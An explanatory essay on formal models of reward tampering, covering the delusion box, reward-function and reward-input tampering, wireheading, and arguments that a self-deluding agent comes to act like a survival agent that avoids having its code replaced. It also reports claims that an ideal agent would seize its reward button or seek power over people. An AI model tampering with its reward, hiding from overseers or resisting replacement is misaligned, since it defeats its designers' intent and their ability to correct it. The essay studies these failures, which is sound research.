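# Formal models of reward tampering and the delusion box, and what they predict about survival and competition

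## What is reward tampering, and how is an agent modelled?

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing the task that the reward was meant to measure. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which designers give a system a number, the reward, after each action instead of specifying what it should do. A learning procedure then finds behaviour that makes the total reward as large as possible. This works only as well as the reward tracks the task, and an agent that can interfere with whatever produces the reward may reach a high total faster that way than by doing the task.

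Ring and Orseau described one version of the problem mathematically in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave idealized agents a "delusion box", a mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations, including its reward, before it receives them. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues used graphs of cause and effect, called causal influence diagrams, to work out which designs give an agent a reason to tamper. In both papers, reward is a number that a machine stores and adds up, regardless of whether the agent feels any pleasure.

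Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used an office-cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to illustrate several kinds of accident in machine learning. They wrote that a robot rewarded for an office free of messes might disable its own vision, cover the messes with something opaque, or hide from the people who would point out new ones. For a specific version of this example, suppose that a camera on the ceiling photographs the floor, and a program on a nearby computer searches each photograph for dark marks on the pale tiles. The program sends the robot a 1 if it finds none and a 0 otherwise.

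### The loop and the rule

The usual model divides the world into an agent and an environment that take turns. At each time step the agent outputs an action, and the environment changes in response and returns an observation. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the observation consists of the reward and everything else (for the robot, its own sensor readings). The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. In *AIXIJS*, a thesis written around a software demonstration of such agents, Aslanides (2016) points out that this model is dualistic. It places the agent outside its environment, whereas a real robot's computer is in the same office as the dirt. Ring and Orseau introduced the delusion box as a step away from that idealization.

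Five things specify an agent completely in Ring and Orseau's version: the actions open to it, the observations it can receive, a utility function $u$ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to any history, a horizon function $w$ that sets how much utility at each future step counts, and a prior $\rho$, which holds the agent's initial degrees of belief about what environment it is in. After a history $h$, at time $t$, the agent takes the action

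$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao),\qquad v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a}\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao).$$

For each available action, the agent considers every observation that might follow. It takes the utility of the resulting history, weights it by the horizon, and adds the value of the best next action, calculated the same way. It then averages these totals, weighted by the probability of each observation, and chooses the action with the highest average.

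For the reinforcement-learning agent, $u(h)$ is the latest reward in the history. Ring and Orseau gave this agent a horizon that counts each of the next $m$ steps in full and ignores later ones. Another common choice is to shrink the weight by a constant factor per step. To measure how far ahead such an agent plans, Aslanides defines an "effective horizon", the number of steps within which all but a chosen small fraction of the total weight falls. With a factor of 0.9 per step, 95 per cent of the weight lies within 29 steps; with 0.99, it lies within about 300.

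An example with invented figures illustrates the rule. Mopping takes the robot four steps, during which the reward is 0. The floor then stays clean, and the reward is 1 per step. Over a horizon of ten steps, mopping is worth 6. Taping a photograph of a clean floor over the camera lens takes one step and is worth 9 if the tape holds. If the tape gives way, the robot has lost a step but can still mop, for a total of 5. If the tape holds with probability $p$, taping the photograph is worth $5+4p$ on average, which is more than 6 when $p$ is above one quarter. The threshold is the same over a thousand steps. But if a fallen photograph would lead the office manager to scrap the robot, a failed attempt is worth 0, and the threshold rises to two thirds over ten steps and 99.7 per cent over a thousand.

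Utility is a function of the history, which contains only what reached the agent, not the state of the floor itself. If a clean floor and a taped-up photograph lead to the same history, the rule assigns them the same value.

The rule does not specify the prior. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the ideal agent on which Ring and Orseau modelled theirs, does. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) credits Epicurus with the advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, Ockham with the preference for simple ones, Bayes with the way to combine them, and the mathematician Richard Bellman with the method of planning once the odds are known. AIXI's hypotheses are all the computable environments, meaning all the programs that could be generating its observations. A program of $n$ bits gets the weight $2^{-n}$, so one that is ten bits longer than another that fits the history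 equally well gets about a thousandth of the weight. No computer can compute this exactly, but researchers have built approximations, one of which learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simplified poker without being given the rules.

Ring and Orseau study agents that nobody can build because, they argue, only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and this guarantee helps in thinking about the limits of computable ones. If such an agent tampers with its reward, the cause can't be weak reasoning, and more computing power won't fix it. A real system might not do the same, because it may fall so far short of AIXI that it never finds a way to tamper. The strategy is also optimal only given the agent's prior. Aslanides reviews proofs that AIXI can stop exploring too early, and that an unlucky choice of prior can keep it in a single course of behaviour forever.

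Much of the later work uses a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a rule that assigns rewards. The next state depends only on the present state and action, and the agent can observe the full state.

In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state directly and receives only an observation that depends on it. The agent may therefore need to remember the whole history to act well. Aslanides treats the POMDP as the general case, since any environment becomes Markovian once its hidden state includes enough of the past. Modelling tampering by false information requires this kind of model, because sensor readings must be able to differ from the actual state.

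### Three rewards for one floor

Standard MDPs include the assumption that the designer can attach a reward to each state so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption and distinguish three things that "reward" usually covers. The observed reward is the number the agent receives, here the 0 or 1 that reaches the robot. The implemented reward function is the physical mechanism that computes that number, here the program that looks for dark marks. The intended reward is the number the robot would get if reward tracked what its designers wanted, namely a clean floor.

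In their notation, the observed reward at time $t$ is $R(S_t;\Theta^R_t)$ and the intended reward is $R(S_t;\Theta^R_*)$. Both depend on the same state $S_t$, but $\Theta^R_t$ represents the installed reward function and $\Theta^R_*$ the one the designers had in mind. If the installed function takes an observation as input instead of the state, a further parameter $\Theta^O_t$ describes how that observation depends on the state, as the robot's photograph depends on the floor.

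Observed and intended reward agree on most days, but they can differ in several ways. The robot might spread coffee over the whole floor until every tile is the same brown. The photograph is then accurate and the program runs as written, but its author never thought of a floor with no pale tiles. This is gaming a bad reward function. The robot might instead get into the computer and edit the program so that it always returns 1, which is reward-function tampering, a change to $\Theta^R_t$. It might also tape a photograph over the lens, which is reward-input tampering, a change to $\Theta^O_t$. The delusion box is the standard case of reward-input tampering.

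| What the robot does | Photograph matches the floor | Program intact | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mops | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Stains every tile the same brown (gaming) | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Edits the program (reward-function tampering) | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| Tapes a photograph over the lens (reward-input tampering) | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |

Other examples fall into the same categories. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a boat-racing agent that games its reward by circling in a loop where the observed reward is high and the true reward is 0. For function tampering, Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set the score directly. For input tampering, they give the example of a hypothetical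 self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

Engineers often train the reward function on people's judgements, so there is no hand-written program to edit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the physical process. A person's feedback goes into a memory location, or a program turns observations into a number and stores that. The training procedure then reads the memory and adjusts the agent. Each stage is physical, so an agent might reach it. Everitt and colleagues count interference with the program's output, or with the feedback that trains it, as function tampering too.

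The border between gaming and input tampering is less firm than it looks in the table. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with the input when it changes the relation between the task and the observation beyond the "intended range of variation". They need the qualification because harmless acts also change that relation, as when a robot with a camera on its head turns. If a robot drags a rug over a stain, its camera still works and the rug is really there. Whether this counts as tampering depends on whether the designers meant rugs to stay put, and inspecting the camera or the code would not settle that. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming in one passage but call input tampering a variety of gaming in another. Function tampering also depends on interpretation, since someone has to decide which part of the environment is the reward function and which influences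 on it are legitimate. "Tampering" describes what the agent does from the designers' point of view, and the agent's decision rule contains no term for it.

"Reward hacking" is the broadest term. Amodei and colleagues apply it to any clever, easy solution that formally maximizes the objective but perverts its intent, which covers all the misbehaviour in the table, and they call it a generalization of wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) also treats wireheading as a kind of reward hacking, but distinguishes it for a practical reason. The remedy for ordinary reward hacking is a better task specification, whereas wireheading requires an architecture that prevents the agent from gaining control of its reward signal. For example, a perfect stain detector would prevent the brown floor but not the edited program.

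Authors have used "wireheading" for different parts of the process. The 2025 paper ties it to the observation channel, while Everitt and colleagues record its use for changes to the reward program or its output. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a formula that covers both uses. An inner reward $\check r$, the true utility of the state, passes through a self-delusion function $d$, and the agent receives $r=d(\check r)$. If a sensor is altered to always report 1, $d$ returns 1 for every input. The formula is compact but doesn't specify where the change occurred, and a corrupted program and a corrupted input need different remedies. "Reward tampering" is a safer general term than "wireheading", which is older and looser.

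### Rats, drugs and the reward button

The older word, "wireheading", alludes to brain-stimulation experiments. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported on rats that could press a lever to send current through an electrode in their brains. Everitt and colleagues cite this work as a real case of tampering. They write that the rats soon became addicted to pressing the lever and went without food and sleep, and that doctors have seen similar effects in patients with implanted electrodes.

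Hutter announced his theory of AIXI on a mailing list in April 2002. The next day the computer engineer Wei Dai objected, in *Re: decision theory papers* (Dai, 2002), that the model puts the evaluation of the agent's decisions into the environment. He argued that unless the evaluator is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will exploit the evaluator's weaknesses and collect rewards without accomplishing anything, and he gave drug abusers as an example. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that Hutter's 2005 book discussed the possibility that an advanced agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. Hutter also considered whether AIXI would hack its own reward feedback in a setting where reward serves survival. He guessed that it would probably resist, because the hack would do little for its long-term survival.

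Most later authors have been less optimistic. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), AIXI would use its intelligence to take control of the reward button, because that is a better way to maximize reward than working out what the person at the button wants. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) review arguments that such an agent would seek arbitrary power, including power over people, to intervene in its own reward.

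A power-seeking agent and a rat that starves at a lever are very different pictures, but they start from the same premise. The rat is probably more familiar, and one of the software demonstrations resembles it. Aslanides ran an approximate AIXI in a small maze with a reward dispenser and one tile that alters the agent so that everything it perceives carries maximum reward. The agent searched for the dispenser until the tile came within its planning horizon of six steps, then went straight to the tile. Afterwards, he writes, it "loses interest in doing anything useful". The maze contained no competitor that could have taken advantage of this.

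Ring and Orseau had already warned that the comparison with drugs is imperfect, since their reinforcement-learning agent, unlike a human user, can still reason and receive information from the world. Even so, the rat example leads easily to the general prediction that self-deluding agents, those that use a delusion box or an equivalent form of tampering, neglect their own survival and therefore lose out to others. On this view, an agent that has fixed its observed reward at the maximum can gain nothing more from the world, so it stops maintaining and defending itself, while agents that have left their rewards alone go on gathering resources.

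## Which agents would use the delusion box?

Olds and Milner's rats pressed a lever for reward, but a designer can build an artificial agent to maximize something else. Ring and Orseau therefore compared four ideal agents that share one decision rule but differ in their utility functions. They argued that agents seeking reward, a goal or correct predictions would all use the delusion box, and that an agent seeking knowledge would mostly not use it.

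### How the box works

Ring and Orseau split the agent's surroundings, which they call the global environment, into two parts. The inner environment is the world proper: for the cleaning robot, the floor, the dirt and the office manager. The delusion box sits between that world and the agent. At each step the inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the box turns it into the observation that the agent receives:

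$$o_t=d(a_t,o^e_t).$$

The agent controls the box by sending it a program, so every action has two parts, $a_t=\langle d_t,a^e_t\rangle$, where $d_t$ is the program the box runs at that step and $a^e_t$ is the act the inner environment responds to. Nothing in the inner environment can read $d_t$. At the start, the box runs the identity function, which leaves every observation unchanged.

One possible action for the robot is "report a reward of 1 whatever the photograph shows, and mop the next tile". Another is "report a reward of 1 whatever the photograph shows, and roll out of the building". Because both parts of an action happen in the same step, an agent with a delusion box never has to choose between deluding itself and doing something else with its motors. Taping a photograph over the lens, by contrast, took the robot a step.

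The program can overwrite only the reward and leave the robot's sensor readings unchanged, or it can replace the whole observation.

Ring and Orseau meant the box to stand for any mechanism with this effect. They thought an intelligent agent would probably find one, because an agent in the real world has a great deal of control over its immediate surroundings, which include its own inputs. They also assumed that the agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts, but has already explored enough for $P(DB)$, the probability it assigns to the existence of a delusion box, to be as high as each argument requires. Finally, they assumed that nothing can destroy the agent, but they dropped this assumption in a second construction, where the environment can overwrite the agent's code.

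### Four kinds of utility

| Agent | Utility of a history $h$ | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward in $h$ | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, with the weight halving at each one |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicts its next observation, otherwise 0 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
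| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | Only the step $m$ steps ahead |

The reward-seeking agent is the reinforcement-learning agent from the previous section, with AIXI as a special case. The goal-seeking agent has its goal written into its utility function, so it needs no external reward. However, the goal is a condition on the agent's observations, not on the world, and the agent can reach it only once. The prediction-seeking agent guesses the observation that its prior and history make most probable, and scores a point when it is right.

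The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of all the environment programs that would have produced the history $h$. When an observation arrives that some of those programs would not have produced, they drop out and $\rho(h)$ falls. A small $\rho(h)$ therefore means that the agent has ruled out a large share of what it once thought possible. (Strictly, $-\rho(h)$ lies outside the range from 0 to 1 that Ring and Orseau prescribe for utilities, but adding 1 to it would change no decision.) Since only the utility at one distant step counts, the agent can spend many steps learning nothing if that lets it learn more by then.

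### Reward

Ring and Orseau's Statement 1 is that the reward-seeking agent will use the box, because it can send the box a program that replaces the reward with 1, the highest possible value, at every step.

Their argument compares a pessimistic estimate of using the box with an optimistic estimate of abstaining. If the agent sends its program and no box exists, they credit it with nothing. If it abstains and no box exists, they credit it with the maximum reward of 1. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step that the agent expects to earn honestly in a world that does contain a box. Then

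$$v(\text{use})>P(DB),\qquad v(\text{abstain})<P(DB)\,\bar r+\bigl(1-P(DB)\bigr).$$

Using the box is certainly better once $P(DB)$ exceeds the right-hand expression, and rearranging gives

$$P(DB)>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The threshold is 0.50 if honest work yields no reward, 0.67 if it yields an average of 0.5 per step, and 0.91 if it yields an average of 0.9. The mopping robot in the earlier example collected 6 units of reward in ten steps, an average of 0.6, so its threshold is 0.71. An agent that gets the full reward of 1 at every step has a threshold of 1 and therefore no reason to use the box. The length of the horizon doesn't affect the threshold, because a longer horizon multiplies both sides of the comparison by the same factor.

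These figures are upper limits on the confidence an agent needs before it deludes itself. Ring and Orseau claim that the agent uses the box "no later than" the point where $P(DB)$ reaches the threshold. Suppose that in a world without a box, sending the program has no effect and the agent receives its honest reward either way. Then the agent loses nothing by trying the box if it is missing and gains $1-\bar r$ per step if it is there, so any probability above zero is enough. The higher thresholds allow for the possibility that what looks like a command to a box is really an act with bad consequences. A high honest reward reduces the gain from tampering, but it protects the designers much less than a figure of 0.91 might suggest.

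A Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its utility. Ring and Orseau add in a footnote that such a machine would not avoid the delusion box either. The proof requirement does not prevent this, because the box does increase the utility the machine would be reasoning about.

### Goals

According to Statement 2, the goal-seeking agent will also use the box, even though it receives no reward signal, because it judges success by its observations and the box controls those.

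Suppose the robot's goal is to receive three consecutive photographs of a clean floor, and mopping takes seven steps. The robot then needs ten steps to succeed by mopping, but only three if a program in the box supplies the photographs from the first step. The agent's horizon halves the weight of success with each step of delay, so success is worth $2^{-3}$, or one eighth, with the box and $2^{-10}$, or about a thousandth, with mopping.

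In general, if the shortest string of observations that meets the goal has length $n$ and the honest route takes $l$ steps, using the box is worth more than $P(DB)\cdot 2^{-n}$ and abstaining is worth less than $2^{-l}$. The agent uses the box no later than when

$$P(DB)>2^{\,n-l}.$$

For the robot, the threshold is $2^{-7}$, or 0.8 per cent, so the agent would delude itself even if it thought there was a 99 per cent chance that no box exists. The honest route can never be shorter than the faked one, because it must also produce the right observations. If the two are equally long, the threshold is 1 and the argument gives the agent no reason to cheat.

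The tiny threshold comes largely from the horizon that Ring and Orseau chose. If the weight of future success were multiplied by 0.9 at each step instead of one half, saving the same seven steps would give a threshold of $0.9^7$, or 48 per cent. With a factor of 0.99, it would be 93 per cent. A patient goal-seeker loses little by doing the job properly, so this argument implies cheating only when the agent is nearly sure that the box is there. But the agent still gains something by cheating whenever faking is quicker, so a patient agent that becomes certain of the box will use it too.

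### Predictions

The prediction-seeking agent can score easily by controlling its own observations, even though it has no reward to overwrite or goal to fake. If the robot programs the box to return the same photograph of an empty corridor at every step, it will predict every later observation correctly, whatever happens on the floor.

Ring and Orseau argue for Statement 3 on the grounds that such an agent would learn that its world contains a delusion box before it learned everything else about that world. An ideal predictor makes roughly $-\log\rho(q)$ errors before it has learned an environment $q$, because each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses by weight. As an invented example, suppose that the one program describing the office in full has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, and that all the possible worlds containing a delusion box have a combined weight of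 $2^{-20}$. The agent would then make about 20 errors before learning that its world contains a box, and about 1,000 before learning everything about the office. Once the worlds with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to produce something predictable, and it stops making the errors that would have taught it about the office.

This outcome is odd, because a designer might well have built the agent to get a good model of the world. Accurate prediction usually requires understanding the world, but only if the agent can't alter its observations.

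### Knowledge

The delusion box is a poor tool for the knowledge-seeking agent because it lets the agent compose its own observations. The agent can already predict those observations, so they don't help it rule out any hypotheses about its environment.

For example, suppose the agent doesn't know whether each of two closed cupboards is empty or full, or whether there is a delusion box, so it begins with eight equally likely hypotheses. At first $\rho(h)$ is 1. The agent sends the box a program that returns a striped test pattern, and the pattern arrives. This eliminates the four hypotheses without a box, and $\rho(h)$ falls to one half. Sending the program again eliminates no more hypotheses, because all four that remain predict that the pattern will arrive. But if the agent sets the box back to the identity function and opens one cupboard, $\rho(h)$ falls to a quarter, and when it opens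 the other, $\rho(h)$ falls to an eighth.

Ring and Orseau's argument for Statement 4 has the same form. Programs sent to the box cannot reduce $\rho(h)$ below the combined weight of all the worlds that contain a box, but observations of the inner environment can reduce it further, towards the weight of the one true world. So the agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". The word "consistently" is needed because in the example a single use was worth as much as opening a cupboard. The agent avoids using the box to shut out the world, but it could still run a program that scrambles its observations in a way it knows how to undo, since it would lose no information.

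Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, asked Orseau for the intuition behind this result. Orseau replied that an agent cannot fake knowledge by manipulating its environment, because it already knows whatever it would put there. He suspected that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property. He also distinguished knowledge-seeking from learning to predict. An agent that wanted only to predict all its possible futures might jump into a trap where every action led to the same observation, since its predictions would then always be correct, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent gives such a trap no value.

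### Boxes that make noise

Hibbard put a condition on this result in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. He described the knowledge-seeking agent as one that maximizes the entropy of its observations, so it looks for situations where all observations are equally probable. Such an agent may prefer the environment to the box if it cannot predict the environment and programs in the box cannot generate observations at random.

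A box that returns eight fair random bits divides $\rho(h)$ by 256 at each step, and no other source of eight-bit observations could reduce it faster on average. Opening a cupboard only halves it. An agent with the utility $-\rho(h)$ would therefore rather look at the box's endless supply of random bits than at anything else in the office.

The objection does not apply to Ring and Orseau's formal box, because it runs a deterministic program that turns one observation into another. Their broader claim, that the box stands for any mechanism by which an agent alters its inputs, is more vulnerable. A real robot could connect its camera input to a noise generator. And while an ideal agent can predict what its own programs will produce, a real agent has limited computing power. It might run a long calculation in the box whose output it could not predict, and the results would surprise it much as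 random bits would.

Orseau accepted the main point. He told Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments, and that in other environments it might mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. He added that one could well call that self-delusion.

The remedy was to change what counts as knowledge. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes an entropy-seeking agent, whose utility is how improbable its observations were, from an information-seeking agent, whose utility is how much those observations change its beliefs about which environment it is in. Suppose a detuned television shows eight random bits per frame, and both agents already know the picture is pure noise. The entropy-seeking agent gains eight bits of utility per frame for as long as it watches. The information-seeking agent gains nothing, because each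 frame is equally likely under every hypothesis it still holds. If it could gain one bit by opening a cupboard, it would do that instead of watching.

In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) defined an information-seeking agent for environments that include chance. They showed that the agent does not treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. In their toy experiments, the agent behaved as expected.

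This seems to meet Hibbard's objection. Once the agent has learned how the box generates its random bits, further bits will not change its beliefs. It might spend some time testing whether the coin in the box is fair, but it will learn less and less from doing so. If the agent's initial uncertainty is finite, the total information it can expect to gain is also finite, whereas an entropy-seeking agent can get unlimited surprise from a noise source.

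Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That is a much larger claim than Statement 4 supports. A knowledge-seeking robot would study the stains on the office floor, and might make new ones to learn from them, but it would have no reason to mop once it could learn nothing more from mopping. Hibbard objected that such agents have very specialized utility functions and remain liable to what he calls unintended instrumental actions, such as lying to people or spying on them when that raises utility. To prevent self-delusion in agents built for ordinary human purposes, he proposed defining utility on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations.

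### Statements and proofs

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", though they say they give proofs where possible. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, observed that the arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. In his restatement of the reward-seeking case, the key step is that the agent can bring $P(DB)$ arbitrarily close to 1 as it explores, and so it will choose the box.

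A world with a delusion box produces the same observations as an otherwise identical world without one for as long as the box runs the identity function, so an agent can tell them apart only by trying an action that reprograms the box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already done this, and cite earlier work by Orseau for the method of proof. Without that assumption, their conclusion isn't guaranteed, because AIXI can stop exploring too early, as Aslanides made clear in a review of the proofs. The statements about reward, goals and predictions are best read as conditional claims that an agent will use a box if it has come to think one sufficiently probable. The knowledge-seeking agent is probably the most likely of the four to discover the box, because its utility function favours trying unfamiliar actions.

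Statement 4 has another weakness. Ring and Orseau argue the first three statements for agents that learn, but the fourth for an idealized agent that already knows the true environment when it plans. This agent's utility is still $-\rho(h)$, calculated from the original prior, so it picks the actions whose results would have ruled out the most for an agent that didn't know the environment. They say only that they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

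Later proofs make that expectation more credible. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proved that a knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, meaning that in the long run its choices become as good, by its own standard, as those of an agent that knew the environment from the start. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports the same property for both entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents in all deterministic computable environments, which include worlds with a deterministic delusion box. AIXI has no comparable guarantee because it has to weigh exploring against collecting reward, while a knowledge-seeking agent only has to explore.

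Hibbard pointed out that these informal arguments do not depend on AIXI's particular prior and would hold for any way of assigning probabilities to histories. They also hold if the agent replaces its enormous mixture of hypotheses with the single most probable program, which may include chance. This is closer to what a practical system could do. A designer therefore cannot prevent self-delusion just by giving the agent better beliefs. The first three statements do depend on how the utility function is defined. All three agents calculate utility from observations alone. Hibbard stressed that his own examples of agents that refuse the box do not contradict Ring and Orseau, because those agents calculate utility differently.

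The general theory was also unfinished in 2011 and remained so for a long time. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that Orseau's general setting "hints at (but does not rigorously develop)" a wide class of utility functions for AIXI-like agents. Some of the hypotheses in such an agent's prior predict only the beginning of a history and then stop, so anyone assigning utilities to complete histories has to decide how to treat those that break off. Wyeth and Hutter worked out several ways of doing so and proved that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function. The gap in the 2011 theory barely affects the simple comparison behind the reward-seeking agent's threshold, but it is a reason to treat the four agents as well-chosen examples rather than as the cases of a finished theorem.

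### What a self-deluding agent can still see

The three agents that use the delusion box differ in how much of the world they still observe. The reward-seeking agent can get its maximum by setting its reward to 1 and leaving the rest of its observation unchanged, so it still sees its surroundings, including anyone approaching it. The prediction-seeking agent has to know its whole next observation in advance, so it must replace all of it. The goal-seeking agent has to replace whatever its goal refers to, which in the general case is also everything. Ring and Orseau write that the latter two agents blind themselves to the real world, and that this resembles human drug use more closely than the reward-seeking agent's behaviour does.

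Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, matched the agents to the animal experiments differently from Ring and Orseau. He considered the box precisely analogous to the rat's lever for the reward-seeking agent, because in both cases an action directly raises a reward signal. Agents without a reward signal have nothing that corresponds to the current sent to the rat's brain, so for them the box is only a natural extension of the idea. The two views are compatible, because Hibbard compared how the signal is produced and Ring and Orseau compared what the agent can still perceive. The rat is therefore a misleading guide, since the agent that most resembles it in mechanism is the one that continues to observe its environment.

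An agent that has blinded itself with the delusion box can still return to real observations, because it chooses a new program for the box at every step and can restore the identity function whenever it has a reason to. The goal-seeking robot needs to replace its real observations for only three steps to receive its three photographs. Each time the prediction-seeking robot lets a real observation through, it risks one wrong guess, which over a horizon of a thousand steps would lose it at most a thousandth of its maximum total score.

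In a world that cannot harm it, however, a self-deluding agent gains nothing from its observations. Once the reward-seeking robot is certain that the box works, it expects the same reward of 1 at every step whether it mops the floor, leaves the building or stands still. Ring and Orseau break ties by the alphabetical order of the actions, so their first construction gives no more reason to expect the robot to sit idle than to keep busy.

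## Does a self-deluding agent neglect its survival?

When nothing can harm them, agents that use the delusion box have no reason to look after themselves. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau removed that protection by letting the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They argued that an optimal reward-seeking agent would still use the box, but would otherwise behave exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive. This is nearly the opposite of how a rat behaves when it starves at its lever. The argument rests on several assumptions, and the one about what a dead agent receives matters a great deal.

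### Code that the environment can rewrite

In the new construction, the agent is a program in the inner environment, the part of the world on the far side of the delusion box. The cleaning robot's program, for example, might be stored on a disk in the office, where the manager can get at it. An outside computer of unlimited speed runs whatever program the disk holds. At each step the program outputs $a_t=\langle d_t,a^e_t,c'_t\rangle$, which consists of a program for the box, an act for the inner environment, and a proposed next version of itself. The environment returns $o_t=\langle o''_t,c_t\rangle$, where $o''_t$ is the observation after it has passed through the box and $c_t$ is the code that will run next. The environment may install the version the agent proposed, keep the old one, or install something else. The code does not pass through the box, so the agent cannot disguise it.

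The planning rule changes in one place:

$$v_t(h,a)=\sum_{o=\langle o'',c\rangle}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\bigl[w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t(h',c(h'))\bigr],\qquad h'=hao.$$

Under the earlier rule, the agent assumed it would choose the best action at every later step. Here the next action is $c(h')$, whatever the code $c$ would do after the history $h'$. But the agent still evaluates the results with its own utility function $u$. If the manager might install a program that makes the robot stand in a corner, the original program counts the reward that a robot standing in a corner would receive.

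In this model, an agent dies when its code changes so that it can no longer optimize its utility, even if the robot's body is undamaged.

### The survival agent

For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step when its code is unchanged ($c_t=c_0$) and 0 otherwise. Like the reward-seeker, it counts the next $m$ steps equally. It benefits from exploring when it can do so safely, because understanding its surroundings helps it avoid danger. Ring and Orseau think it would normally leave the delusion box alone, because the box provides no information about threats, but would use it in an environment that rewrites any agent that doesn't.

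According to Statement 5, the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. Suppose a security system wipes the robot's program for one step whenever the robot opens a certain cupboard, and restores it on the next. The survival agent loses one unit of utility each time, so the wipe works as a negative reward. Once the agent thinks it likely enough that the cupboard always has this effect, it will never open the cupboard again. If the manager later disconnects the system and moves the fire alarm into the cupboard, the robot will not find out. Ring and Orseau take the proof method from Orseau's earlier work on AIXI, which can stop exploring for the same reason. A survival agent therefore aims to survive but is not always good at it, and any agent that behaves like one has the same weakness.

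### How the reward-seeker comes to behave like one

Ring and Orseau argue for Statement 6 in a deliberately simple case. The disk can hold only two programs, the original reward-seeker and a "simpleton" that stands for a dead agent. The simpleton always does the same thing in the inner environment, sets the box to return 0, and proposes itself as the next program. The reward-seeker's observation must also have room for both the altered reward and everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward. The robot can then receive a reward of 1 and still see that the floor is dirty and the manager is coming.

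The reward-seeker and the survival agent already have the same horizon, so Ring and Orseau need only show that their utilities match at every step. If the original code is running, it can program the box to return 1, and an optimal agent will do so, because any lower reward would be a loss. Intact code therefore implies a reward of 1. Conversely, if the reward is 1, the original code must be running, because the only alternative is the simpleton, which gets 0. The agent's total reward is then simply the number of steps on which its original code runs, and this is what the survival agent maximizes. (The survival agent's definition refers to the code that will run next, and the argument to the code that has just run. This one-step difference matters only at the far edge of the horizon.)

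In a harmless office, the self-deluding robot had no reason to prefer mopping to standing still. Suppose instead that the manager has a 1 per cent chance of replacing its program at each step it spends in the open office, and a 0.1 per cent chance at each step it spends in a storeroom. Over a thousand steps, the robot expects a total reward of about 99 in the office and about 632 in the storeroom, so it goes to the storeroom. An honest robot earns an average of 0.6 per step by mopping, and there is nothing to mop in the storeroom. It stays in the office because it expects about 59 there and 0 in the storeroom. The self-deluding robot has a 37 per cent chance of still running its own code at the end, and the honest one has almost none. With these invented figures, the box helps the robot survive because a lower risk of replacement is all the robot can gain by moving.

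Ring and Orseau are more cautious about real-world agents. They write that optimal ones with access to a delusion box can behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". They also think it reasonable to assume that an agent that has to learn about its environment will behave similarly, and identically in the limit.

### What the argument assumes

Statement 6 assumes that death gives a reward of 0 and the box gives a reward of 1. It also assumes that the agent still receives true information despite the box, has a horizon long enough to include the danger, acts optimally, and already knows its environment.

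The agent would make the same choices if the box gave a reward of 0.5 per step instead of 1, as long as honest work never gave more, because every total would halve. But if honest work sometimes gave more than the box, the agent would accept some danger to get the higher reward. A box that needs upkeep also changes the agent's behaviour, because a robot that has taped a photograph over its lens has to guard the tape as well as its code.

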